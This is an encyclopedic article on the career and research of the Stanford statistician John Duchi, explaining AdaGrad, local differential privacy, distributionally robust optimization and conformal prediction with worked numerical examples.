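# John Duchi: career, research and students

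## Education, appointments and honors

John C. Duchi is a computer scientist and statistician at Stanford University, where he is an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering. He works on the theory of machine learning, especially optimization, privacy and the reliability of trained models. Outside his field, he is probably best known for AdaGrad, a 2011 training method that gives each parameter of a model its own step size. His later work on local differential privacy and distributionally robust optimization added to his reputation. Local differential privacy protects people by randomizing their data before anyone collects it, and distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to the observed one.

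### Stanford, Google and Berkeley

Duchi received both a B.S. (with distinction) and an M.S. in computer science from Stanford in 2007, according to the CV on his website (Duchi, 2025). His profile on the engineering school's site, Stanford University's *John Duchi*, dates the master's degree to 2008. That profile also lists him as an associate professor in the heading but an assistant professor in the text, so the CV is the safer source.

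In 2006 and 2007, Duchi was a research assistant to Daphne Koller, a Stanford professor of computer science. That work led to his first conference paper, on finding the most probable state of a model with many interacting variables. In his doctoral thesis, *Multiple Optimality Guarantees in Statistical Learning* (2014), he thanks Koller and her colleague Gal Elidan for showing him how much fun research is and how much work it takes. He credits Stephen Boyd, a Stanford engineer, with getting him interested in optimization.

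He then spent a year at Google as a software engineer (2007–2008) and began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008. He returned to Google every summer from 2009 to 2014 to work for Yoram Singer, a machine learning researcher. The Berkeley professors Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright co-advised his doctorate, and Duchi calls Singer his "surrogate advisor", the one who kept him in touch with practical problems. His papers from these years fit that description fairly well. With Singer he mostly wrote about fast algorithms for data with very many features, and with Jordan and Wainwright he wrote more about limits that no algorithm can beat. He held a US Department of Defense fellowship from 2009 to 2012 and a Facebook fellowship in 2012–2013. He received an M.A. in statistics in 2012 and a Ph.D. in computer science in 2014.

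Stanford hired Duchi as an assistant professor of statistics and electrical engineering from September 1, 2014. In an early CV from that post, he also listed a secondary, or courtesy, appointment in computer science. Stanford's *Report of the president* (2021) records his promotion to associate professor with tenure from September 1, 2021. He has taught courses ranging from introductory probability and matrix methods to graduate classes on convex optimization and information theory. Since 2020 he has been an associate editor of the journal *Mathematical Programming*.

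Duchi does not seem to have become a full professor since. Stanford's *Faculty Milestone Celebration* (2026) names the 202 faculty members who gained tenure or a full professorship between fall 2022 and winter 2026, and he is not among them, though a promotion later in 2026 would have come too late for the list. His home page, *John Duchi*, still gives his rank as associate professor. Some Stanford pages, such as his entry at Stanford Bio-X, an interdisciplinary institute, still list him as an assistant professor, which has been out of date since 2021.

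### The thesis

Classical statistics studies how accurate a method becomes as it gets more data. In his thesis, Duchi examined how that accuracy changes when the method must also use little computation, keep people's data private, or run on many machines that can exchange only a limited number of bits. While still at Berkeley, he gave a talk at Princeton, *Computation, Communication, and Privacy Constraints on Learning*, in which he proposed measuring the effects of all these constraints by expected error. The effect of a privacy rule, for example, is the extra error it forces on even the best method.

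To make this precise, he needs to define error. A **loss** measures how wrong a model's prediction is on one example. If a model predicts 6 and the right answer is 10, the squared loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The **risk** is the average loss over the distribution that the examples come from, including examples nobody has collected.

Risk under a single distribution is too easy a test. Suppose the task is to estimate the bias of a coin. A "method" that ignores the flips and always answers "fair" makes no error at all when the coin is fair, and it is useless for any other coin. Duchi therefore follows the statistician Abraham Wald and scores each method by its error on the worst distribution in some family. The **minimax rate** is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, as a function of the amount of data n:

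minimax rate = inf (over methods) sup (over distributions) E[error]

Here "inf" picks the best method and "sup" the worst distribution for it.

The thesis works through the example of a coin. Heads count as +1 and tails as −1, so the unknown mean lies between −1 and 1, and error is measured as squared error. The average of n flips has an expected error of at most 1/n. To show that no method can do much better, suppose the coin is one of two, with mean +δ or −δ. An estimate closer to the wrong mean has a squared error of at least δ². If δ = 1/√(6n), the two coins produce such similar sequences of flips that even the best test picks the wrong one at least a quarter of the time. The worst-case expected error of every method is therefore at least ¼ · 1/(6n) = 1/(24n), so the minimax rate is 1/n up to a constant factor.

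All this was textbook material in 2014. Duchi's contribution is to take the "inf" only over methods that respect some limit, and he calls the result the constrained minimax risk. Much of the proof strategy still applies. Under a privacy rule or a cap on communication, a method works with a degraded version of the data, which consists of randomized answers under the privacy rule and short messages under the cap. The proof must then establish how much harder it is to tell the two coins apart using the degraded data. Several of the thesis's main technical results are inequalities that bound how much information these data retain.

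For computation he counts gradients. The **gradient** is the direction and rate at which the loss rises fastest as the model's parameters change. Take a model with one parameter θ that predicts θ·x, with θ = 3, and an example with x = 2 and right answer 10. The prediction is 6, the loss is 16 and the gradient is 2 · (6 − 10) · 2 = −16. The minus sign means that the loss falls as θ grows. A **stochastic gradient method** repeatedly moves the parameters against a gradient computed from one or a few examples:

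new θ = old θ − α · gradient

With a step size α of 0.05, θ moves from 3 to 3.8, the prediction from 6 to 7.6 and the loss from 16 to 5.76. The method then draws another example and repeats the update. A single example gives only a noisy estimate of the direction that would lower the risk, but this estimate takes little computation. The exact direction can't be computed because nobody knows the true distribution.

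Whether many noisy steps end up somewhere good depends on the shape of the function. A function f is **convex** if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, or in symbols

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

Every local minimum of a convex function, such as a bowl-shaped one, is also a global minimum. A method that keeps going downhill therefore cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum, which makes guarantees possible. Suppose the parameters stay within a distance r of the best ones and the gradients have a typical size of at most M. With the step size r/(M√n), the average of the parameters over n steps has an expected risk within rM/√n of the best possible. Halving this bound takes four times as many examples. The guarantee is much older than the thesis. Duchi adds adaptive methods, including AdaGrad, that reach such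 rates without knowing M in advance, and proofs that for some problems no method limited to n gradients can do better by more than a constant factor.

He half-jokingly sums up the thesis as a study of "what good a little noise can do". Evaluating a non-smooth loss function at randomly shifted points smooths it and speeds up optimization. Adding noise to people's data protects their privacy, and the statistical structure of the problem shows how little noise is enough. When many machines each solve a problem on their own share of the data, their answers are noisy estimates of the true answer, and averaging them is often nearly as good as pooling all the data.

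An optimality proof can prevent much fruitless searching, since nobody needs to look for a method with a better rate under the same limits. But "optimal" means less here than in ordinary speech. Proofs of this kind leave out constant factors, and in the coin example the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 24. The worst distribution in the family may look nothing like the data an engineer actually has. Counting gradients leaves out memory and much else that determines how long a program runs. Duchi himself writes of "the nebulous notion of computation" and picks gradients as a measure that is practical and allows proofs. The guarantees for convex losses do not apply to deep neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

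### Honors and grants

Duchi's thesis earned him his first major individual honor, one of two honorable mentions for the 2014 doctoral dissertation award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. ACM cited his work on the tradeoffs among computation, communication and privacy. He shared $10,000 with John Criswell, whose dissertation was on securing operating systems. The main award went to another Berkeley graduate, Matei Zaharia, for the work behind the data-processing system Apache Spark. Berkeley also gave Duchi its C.V. Ramamoorthy Distinguished Research Award that year.

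Most of the honors that followed are of the kind that goes to promising people early in a career. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives its CAREER awards to junior faculty who could become role models in both research and education, as Stanford University's *Five Stanford faculty receive NSF CAREER Award* explains in an item about other winners. Duchi's ran from February 2016 to January 2021 under the title "The Optimal Use of Data". The abstract, which the academic genealogy site Neurotree reproduces, opens with nearly the same sentence as the thesis, and the program is recognizably the same one carried further. It has three parts:

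- connecting learning and optimization to concrete computing costs, such as memory accesses and the synchronization of distributed machines;
- procedures that adapt to messy data with many extreme values, and what that robustness costs in accuracy;
- the tension between accurate estimates and the disclosure of sensitive data.

Robustness, a new topic in Duchi's grants, became the sole focus of his second NSF grant, "Robustness and Confidence in Machine-Learned Systems" (2020–2023), which covered whether people can trust a model's predictions when the data change or when the predictions affect a rare group of people. Duchi also had grants from Toyota, with his Stanford colleague Peter Glynn, and from Samsung. In another NSF project, he and the engineer Erin MacDonald worked on a faucet that would use learning algorithms from Duchi's field to learn its user's preferences and save water.

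Duchi received a Sloan Fellowship in Mathematics in 2017. The fellowship supports young scientists based on their past work and is not tied to a particular project. In 2019, the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, chose him as a Young Investigator for a proposal called "Practical Optimality Guarantees in Estimation and Learning", according to Stanford University's *John Duchi receives 2019 ONR Young Investigator Award*. The proposal's title is close to that of his thesis, with "practical" added. In 2020, he received the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) Early Career Prize in Optimization, awarded for a young researcher's contributions to the field.

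The paper awards are easier to attach to particular results:

| Year | Award | Paper and subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Best student paper, International Conference on Machine Learning | "On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms": whether methods that learn to rank items arrive at the best ranking once they have enough data |
| 2017 | Best paper, Neural Information Processing Systems | "Variance Based Regularization with Convex Objectives": training that takes account of how much the loss varies as well as its average |
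| 2018 | Best student paper, INFORMS Applied Probability Society (Duchi as advisor) | "Statistics of Robust Optimization": confidence statements built from robust optimization |
| 2020 | SIGEST award, SIAM | "First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization": using only gradients on a quadratic function that need not be convex |
| 2023 | Best student paper, Conference on Learning Theory | "A Pretty Fast Algorithm for Adaptive Private Mean Estimation": estimating an average while protecting the people in the data |

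Duchi was a student when he won the first of these awards, with Lester Mackey and Jordan. The 2018 and 2023 student awards went to students he was supervising. Two of his doctoral students were coauthors on other winning papers, Hongseok Namkoong on the 2017 paper and Yair Carmon on the SIGEST paper.

In 2025 the International Congress of Basic Science gave a Frontiers of Science Award to "Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation", the 2018 journal article in which Duchi, Wainwright and Jordan presented their results on local privacy. Duchi lists the award, the latest honor in his CV, as declined and gives no reason. In July 2025 he was a semi-plenary speaker at ICCOPT, a continuous optimization conference in Los Angeles.

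## Methods from the Google and Berkeley years: AdaGrad and local privacy

AdaGrad came out of Duchi's work with Singer, and his results on local privacy out of his doctoral work with Jordan and Wainwright.

### AdaGrad

Suppose a program has to sort news articles by topic, with one feature for each word or pair of words. There may be millions of features, but each article contains only a few thousand. Some of the most informative features are rare. A central banker's name may appear in only four of ten thousand articles but identify the topic each time. A linear model has one parameter per feature, and the gradient for that parameter is zero whenever the feature is absent. An ordinary stochastic gradient method uses a single step size for all parameters and usually shrinks it over time, so the parameter for a rare feature gets few updates, most of them when the steps are already small. Practitioners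 used to compensate by giving rare words extra weight by hand.

Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, replaced this handwork with a rule. (Elad Hazan was at IBM when the conference version appeared in 2010.) For each parameter, AdaGrad adds up the squares of all its gradients so far and divides the step by the square root of the sum:

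new θᵢ = old θᵢ − α · gᵢ / √(sum of gᵢ² up to now)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for parameter i on the current example and α is the base step size. Suppose the gradient has size 1 whenever a feature appears. At the feature's 100th appearance, the sum of squared gradients is 100, so the parameter moves by 0.1α. At the fourth appearance of a rarer feature, the sum is only 4, so its parameter moves by 0.5α.

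The paper also describes a version that tracks how the gradients of different parameters vary together. It requires the square root of a matrix with a row and column for each parameter, which is infeasible to compute with millions of parameters, so "AdaGrad" nearly always means the simpler version.

The guarantee for AdaGrad concerns its **regret**. Examples arrive one at a time over T rounds, and in each round the method must commit to parameters θₜ before it learns the loss. Regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters, chosen afterwards with every example in view:

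regret(T) = Σₜ lossₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ lossₜ(θ)

If the losses add up to 120 over 1,000 rounds and the best fixed parameters would have scored 100, the regret is 20, or 0.02 per round. Nothing here requires the examples to come from a fixed distribution. An adversary may pick them. For convex losses and a suitable α, Duchi and colleagues prove that

regret(T) ≤ √2 · D · Σᵢ √(Σₜ gₜ,ᵢ²)

where D is the farthest that any single parameter gets from its best value. With gradients of size 1, a feature that appears four times adds only 2 to the outer sum, however long the training lasts. Suppose each parameter lies between −1 and 1 and the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i². The bound then grows like log d · √T, where d is the number of features. The standard bound for a single step size grows like √d · √T. For d = 10,000, log d is about 9 and √d is 100.

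In their main experiment, they sorted about 800,000 Reuters news articles using some two million features. They trained on three quarters of the articles in a single pass, tested on the rest and averaged the results of four such runs. On economics articles, AdaGrad cut the error rates of two standard methods from 5.1% and 5.8%, both to 4.4%. On commerce articles, it cut them from 6.4% and 11.1%, both to 5.3%. AROW, an earlier method that also adapts to the data, fell in between, with error rates of 4.9% on economics and 6.1% on commerce.

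The results were less one-sided in other experiments. AROW did slightly better than AdaGrad at predicting incomes from census data. On handwritten digits, where the features were not sparse, an older non-adaptive algorithm had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 6.6% for AdaGrad.

### When per-parameter steps are the right choice

A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller regret, because the larger bound may be loose. In *Necessary and Sufficient Geometries for Gradient Methods* (2019), Duchi and Daniel Levy, then his doctoral student, call such comparisons "prima facie illogical" and prove that the regret itself can differ. They let the parameters range over a box and give the gradients very different scales in different coordinates. For any single step size, they construct a sequence of losses on which the ordinary gradient method's regret is larger than AdaGrad's by a factor of order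 √d. On a box, AdaGrad's regret is at most √2 times what the best fixed set of per-parameter step sizes, picked in hindsight, would give.

Whether this carries over to other problems depends on the shape of the set of allowed parameter values. Levy and Duchi call a set quadratically convex if squaring the coordinates of every point in it produces a convex set. If such a set is also symmetric, some fixed choice of per-parameter step sizes is optimal up to a constant factor under most of the usual ways of measuring gradients.

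A box and a disc pass this test, but the diamond |θ₁| + |θ₂| ≤ 1 fails it. The diamond contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the midpoint of their squared coordinates is (½, ½). The point with those squared coordinates is about (0.71, 0.71), which lies outside the diamond. On a d-dimensional diamond, every method with fixed per-parameter steps can be worse than the best possible by a factor of order √(d/log d), which is about 33 for d = 10,000. A different algorithm, mirror descent, achieves the best rate there.

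Engineers typically use diamond-shaped constraints when they expect only a few features to matter. AdaGrad suits the opposite case, where each example has few features but most features matter to some degree. Levy and Duchi leave open how closely adaptive methods approach the best step sizes on quadratically convex sets in general, and ask whether worst-case performance is the right measure.

### From AdaGrad to Adam and Muon

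AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients can only grow. With gradients of size 1, the step after 10,000 updates is 1% of α. Shrinking steps help in a convex problem because they let the noise average out near the minimum. But the losses of deep neural networks are not convex, and the loss surface around the parameters late in training may look nothing like it did at the start. Large gradients from early in training still keep the steps small.

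RMSProp, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in an online course in 2012, replaces AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients with a moving average that gradually drops old gradients. If the gradients keep a size of 1, the average stays at 1 and the step stays at α. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, also averages the gradients themselves, which smooths the direction of the steps. With both methods, engineers lower α on a separate schedule. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar constructed simple convex problems on which Adam never converges to the minimum, because the average gives too little lasting weight to large gradients that are rare but informative. AdaGrad was meant to solve a similar problem.

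Going into 2026, AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, was still the usual choice in published recipes for large language models. The main alternative was Muon, which works on whole matrices of parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 2025. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, a 2018 method by Singer and two colleagues that approximates the matrix version of AdaGrad efficiently enough to be practical. AdaGrad itself is now used mainly in advertising and recommendation systems, whose data closely resemble the news articles above.

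### Local privacy

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to get honest statistics on embarrassing questions. Each person lets chance decide whether to answer truthfully, so no single answer proves anything. This is randomized response, and it is the simplest case of **local differential privacy**. In general, a person with data x sends out a random message Z. The guarantee has a parameter ε. For any two possible values x and x′ and any set S of messages, it requires that

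P(Z in S, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z in S, given x′)

When ε is small, every message is almost as likely under one data value as under another, and when ε is 0, the message doesn't depend on the data at all. The better-known central form of differential privacy applies only to what a trusted collector publishes. Under the local form, the collector holds only randomized data, so hackers or a subpoena can get nothing else from it. Duchi and Ruan (2018) point out in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* that Apple and Google have both used local differential privacy in their products.

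For a yes-or-no question with ε = ln 3, each person tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) = 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, the maximum the guarantee allows. Someone who initially considers both answers equally likely and guesses a person's true answer from the reply will be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

The collector can still estimate the share p of people whose true answer is yes. The expected share of yes answers is ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2, so the collector doubles the observed share and subtracts ½. If 40% say yes, the estimate is 30%.

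Doubling the share also doubles its random error. When p is one half, truthful and randomized answers both behave like fair coin flips, so the variance of the estimate rises from 1/(4n) to 1/n. The survey then needs four times as many people as one with truthful answers to reach the same accuracy. At ε = 0.1, where people tell the truth only 52.5% of the time, it needs about 400 times as many.

No scheme can improve on this by more than a constant factor, as Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright showed first in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) and then in the fuller journal version, *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016). The proof uses the two nearly fair coins from Duchi's thesis. Under any locally private scheme, a randomized message keeps only a fraction of order ε² of the evidence that would tell the coins apart. For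 small ε, local privacy thus cuts the effective sample from n people to about nε². The journal version gives an upper bound of 4nε² for ε up to about 0.66. At ε = 0.1, private answers from a million people are therefore worth at most 40,000 direct answers, and with randomized response they are worth about 2,500.

Local privacy reduces accuracy much more for some problems. Suppose a survey of n people estimates the mean of a quantity with no upper limit but a variance of at most 1. An ordinary survey has a squared error of about 1/n, while the best locally private method has about 1/√(nε²). With ε = 1 and up to constant factors, matching the accuracy of 10,000 ordinary answers takes 100 million private ones, because the noise must be large enough to hide any one person's value, which could be enormous.

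When each person holds d numbers rather than one, the effective sample size for estimating their averages falls further, to about nε²/d with the best mechanism. Adding independent noise to every coordinate reduces it by another factor of d. Duchi and colleagues instead draw a random point on a sphere, choosing it with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) from the half that faces the person's true data. In an experiment on drug-use records, a mechanism of this kind had about one fifth of the mean squared error of standard noise. Without privacy, statisticians can find a single nonzero average among far more quantities than there are people, but under local privacy this becomes impossible once there are as many quantities as people, if nobody's randomization may depend on earlier answers.

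### Is the price too high?

The obvious objection to differential privacy is that it sacrifices too much accuracy. Duchi and colleagues themselves call it "conceivably overly stringent for statistical practice" and cite the statistician Stephen Fienberg, who with coauthors had complained that it gave unacceptably poor results on published tables of counts.

The worst-case analysis may overstate the difficulty of real problems. Duchi and Ruan tested this possibility with a finer measure of difficulty. They fixed the distribution that the data come from, looked for the single alternative that is hardest to distinguish from it, and asked how well the best private method does on that pair.

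For yes-or-no questions, the difficulty of estimating the true share under local privacy doesn't depend on what that share is. Without privacy, a rare trait is easy to measure, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 1% of people have the trait, the variance of the ordinary estimate is 0.0099/n. Randomized response at ε = ln 3 raises it to 0.76/n, an increase of about 77 times, compared with 4 times when half of people have the trait. In high dimensions, estimation remains difficult even under weaker definitions of privacy, or when each person's randomization can depend on earlier answers. On a problem of predicting protein expression, methods tuned to the actual distribution beat those designed for the worst case, but privacy still reduced accuracy considerably.

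Duchi's other reply came out of work at Apple. In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) accept that small values of ε are impractical for large models. In federated learning, phones compute updates to a shared model and send only those updates. The updates can still expose private data, because for many simple models they are just a multiple of the user's data. But in a simulation with 500 parameters, training under local privacy did no better than random guessing until ε reached about 60.

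They therefore propose a much larger ε and a weaker guarantee. Suppose an onlooker, such as a curious employee, has at most a chance p of reconstructing someone's data to a given accuracy before seeing the message. Afterwards, the chance is at most e^ε · p. With ε = 10, a chance of one in a billion, which may well be realistic for a photograph, becomes at most one in about 45,000. They also add central noise to the shared model to guard against stronger attackers outside the company.

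They used this scheme to train image classifiers and a next-word predictor at local ε values from 50 to 10,000. Accuracy at the large values was close to that of training without privacy, but small values often reduced it substantially.

This makes private training practical, but the privacy guarantee is much weaker. For a yes-or-no fact, p is already around one half, so the bound gives no protection. At ε = 10, an onlooker who starts from even odds could guess such a fact wrongly as rarely as once in 22,000 tries. At ε = 500, the bound is meaningful only if p is below one in 10²¹⁷. That may hold for a detailed reconstruction of a whole batch of photographs, but not for most single facts about a person. The argument also depends on an assumption about what the onlooker already knows, and the appeal of differential privacy was that it needed no such assumption. *sqSGD* (2022), a federated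 method that also reduces communication, nevertheless uses large ε values on the same grounds.

### With a trusted collector

In some of his later privacy work, Duchi returns to the setting where people trust a collector with their raw data. His CV lists a 2021 paper on private versions of adaptive gradient methods, written with his student Hilal Asi, Kunal Talwar and others. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (Asi, Duchi and Talwar, 2025) studies how to release one number from a larger model, such as the effect of a medical treatment.

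Replacing one person in a study of n people usually changes such an estimate by an amount of order 1/n. Noise of order 1/(nε) is therefore enough to hide any one person's data, apart from a factor that depends on δ, the tiny probability that the guarantee fails. The ordinary sampling error is of order 1/√n. With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the sampling error is about 1/100 and the privacy noise about 1/10,000, so privacy adds very little error. Under local privacy, the added error would be at least as large as the sampling error.

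One person's influence depends on everyone else's data, so the amount of noise can itself reveal private information. The influence is greatest when the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, because a small change in the loss then moves the minimum a long way. Asi and colleagues therefore first compute a private lower bound on the curvature of the loss and use it to set the noise. They prove that essentially no private method can do better for large samples. In tests on simulated and US census data, they found that the procedures succeed in some settings and need more work in others.

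## Making predictions reliable when data change

Most of the guarantees so far concern the average loss and assume that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a speech recognizer has a loss of 0.1 for 90% of its users and a loss of 1.0 for the other 10%, who have an accent that is rare in the training data. The average loss is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1.0 = 0.19, which looks decent even though the recognizer is useless to one user in ten. If the company expands into a region where 40% of people have the accent, the same model has an average loss of 0.46 there.

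Such a **distribution shift**, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, is hard to avoid even for people who try. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which Duchi coauthored, gives the example of two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When other researchers collected new test images by following the original procedures, the accuracy of published models still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11 on ImageNet.

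### The worst nearby distribution

**Distributionally robust optimization** (DRO) picks the model that does best on the worst distribution near the observed one:

min over θ of max over Q near P of E_Q[loss(θ)]

Here P is the distribution of the training data, and Q ranges over a "ball" of distributions within a chosen distance ρ of P. The idea is older than Duchi's work and has roots in control theory, finance and operations research. Duchi mostly studies what it does in machine learning and how much data it needs.

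His usual distance is the chi-square divergence, which depends on the ratio dQ/dP by which Q changes the weight of each kind of case. The ball contains every Q with

½ E[(dQ/dP − 1)²] ≤ ρ

In the speech example, suppose an adversary raises the minority's share from 10% to q. The ratio is q/0.1 for the minority and (1 − q)/0.9 for the majority, so the condition becomes (q − 0.1)²/0.18 ≤ ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the adversary can raise q to at most 0.4. The worst-case loss is then 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 1.0 = 0.46, the same as in the new region.

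The standard deviation of the loss in this example is 0.27, and 0.19 + 0.27 is also 0.46. In general, for chi-square balls,

worst-case loss = mean + √(2ρ) · standard deviation

as long as the ball is small enough that the formula needs no negative weights. In the example it holds up to ρ = 4.5. At that point the minority makes up the whole population and the loss is 1.0, so a larger ball changes nothing.

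Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, built a training method on this link. The average loss on n examples typically differs from the true risk by about the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n. Of two models with the same training loss, the one whose loss varies less is therefore the safer choice. Other researchers had proposed adding a variance penalty to the training loss, but the result is generally not convex, so its minimum is hard to find. The worst-case loss is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Duchi and Namkoong therefore minimize the worst-case loss over a ball of radius ρ/n. This worst-case loss is almost exactly the mean loss plus √(2ρ/n) standard deviations.

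They tested their method on predicting whether HIV cuts a given protein fragment, using 6,590 examples, about a fifth of them positive. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the error rate on the rarer positive class from 18.8% to 14.7% and raised the rate on the common class from 3.2% to 3.3%. The average logistic loss, which ordinary training minimizes, rose from 0.17 to 0.30 on the test data, and they say they cannot explain why the classifications improved anyway.

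A ball that shrinks as the data grow protects only against an unlucky sample. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) keep the radius fixed in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* to protect against real shifts. The adversary then puts most weight on the examples with the highest losses, and the method does not need to know who belongs to a minority. In one experiment, they replaced a small share of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with typed digits and trained a classifier on the mixture. The table gives error rates on typed digits, first for ordinary training and then for DRO with ρ = 50.

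| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% → 16.8% | 30.1% → 26.0% | 35.6% → 38.4% |
| 1% | 6.0% → 5.2% | 10.7% → 5.8% | 8.0% → 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% → 0.6% | 3.4% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.4% |

DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 points. Its gains on typed digits were uneven, and when the training data contained no typed digits, results for the digit 6 got worse. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the effects are sometimes weak because typed digits are not the worst case that DRO optimizes for.

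Robustness can also require more data. The 2018 paper covers a family of divergences with an exponent k, where k = 2 is the chi-square divergence and a smaller k gives the adversary more freedom. For k = 2, the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best possible one shrinks at about the usual rate of 1/√n. For k = 1.5, the rate is about 1/n^(1/3), so halving the gap takes eight times as many examples, rather than four times as many. No method can do much better, because the worst case depends on rare events that a small sample may not contain.

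The user must also choose the size and shape of the ball. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice an important open question and offer two heuristics. One splits the data into five groups by the value of the outcome and picks the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other chooses the setting using a small extra dataset from a group on which models do worse than average. Both worked well in simulations. The formal guarantee covers only shifts inside the ball, and nobody can check beforehand whether future data will stay there.

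### Does DRO give a different classifier?

In classification, DRO may change nothing. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for the loss that counts every error as 1 and every correct answer as 0. If a classifier has error rate p, its loss has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For ρ = 0.5, the variance formula then gives a worst case of 27% for an error rate of 5%, and 40% for an error rate of 10%. The worst case depends only on p and rises with it until it reaches 100%. Ranking classifiers by their worst case is therefore the same as ranking them by ordinary error, whether the errors are spread evenly or all fall on one minority.

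Engineers train with smoother losses, which this result doesn't cover. Hu and colleagues extend it to common smooth losses, but only for models that can represent any function and for unlimited data. For realistic models on yes-or-no problems, they show that any solution DRO reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. A steeper loss can help a minority, as it seems to have done in the HIV experiment, but it can also give a lot of weight to a few mislabeled examples. The objection is weaker in regression, where people usually care about the same loss in training and in use, but the sensitivity to outliers remains.

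Large neural networks raise a different problem because they can fit every training example almost perfectly. If all the losses are near zero, no reweighting can raise the average much. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested a version of DRO that minimizes the loss on the worst of several known groups. One task was to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy overall but 41.1% on the worst group, and DRO also reached 41.1% on that group.

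A much stronger penalty on large parameters stopped the network from memorizing the data. DRO then reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% overall, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8% on the worst group. On a task with bird photographs, DRO helped even without the stronger penalty, raising worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. So DRO can work for deep networks, but often only if something else keeps them from fitting the training data perfectly. Unlike Duchi and Namkoong's version, the group version also needs group labels for the training data.

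### Protecting against altered inputs

A chi-square ball contains only distributions that reweight the existing examples, so it leaves out images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi therefore measure distance by transport, the smallest average movement of examples that turns one distribution into the other. The usual measure of movement from z₀ to z is the squared distance ‖z − z₀‖².

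For deep networks, finding the worst distribution within a fixed budget is intractable, so they charge the adversary a price γ per unit of cost instead. The problem then splits into a separate one for each example:

robust loss at z₀ = max over z of [loss(θ; z) − γ · ‖z − z₀‖²]

At each training step, the method draws an example and uses gradient steps (15 in the experiments) to find the altered input z that maximizes the bracketed expression. It then updates the parameters with the gradient at z. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

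Suppose the input is a single number, the loss is z², the example is z₀ = 1 and γ = 3. The expression to maximize, z² − 3(z − 1)², is an upside-down parabola. It peaks at z = 1.5 with a value of 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, and gradient steps find the peak easily. With γ = 0.5, the expression grows without limit as z moves away from the example. For a peak to exist, the penalty has to outweigh the curvature of the loss. That requires a smooth loss, whose curvature has a limit, and a large γ, which keeps the alterations small. Networks with the ReLU activation have kinks, and finding the worst alteration for them is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Sinha and colleagues use a smoother activation.

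The robust loss also gives a certificate. For every budget ρ of average transport cost, with high probability,

worst-case loss ≤ γρ + average robust loss on the training data + sampling error

Ignoring sampling error, the bound in the example is 3ρ + 1.5. At ρ = 0.25, the squared distance from 1 to 1.5, the bound equals the true worst case of 2.25. At ρ = 1, the bound is 4.5, while the true worst case is 4. The bound holds for any ρ but is tight only near the value that the chosen penalty produces.

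The certificate limits an average loss and does not show that any particular image is safe. Its sampling error grows with the model's complexity, and Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical settings. In their test on handwritten digits, the penalty on altering images was high enough to meet the theory's requirement for 98% of the training examples. The resulting classifier resisted small alterations better than those trained with three established defenses. All four kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. The new classifier did worse than the others against large alterations, where the theory no longer applies.

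### Conformal prediction

In *Robust Validation*, Duchi and his coauthors are more skeptical of robust training. They write that robust models are often conservative, seem to give up accuracy and may still fail under natural shifts. They propose keeping the model and attaching a reliable measure of uncertainty to its predictions.

Their starting point is **conformal prediction**, which turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering it in the 1990s. The split version works like this for α = 0.1:

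1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside n other examples, say 99, for calibration.
2. Score each calibration example by how wrong the model is, for instance by the distance between the prediction and the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1) = 90 as the threshold τ.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would be at most τ.

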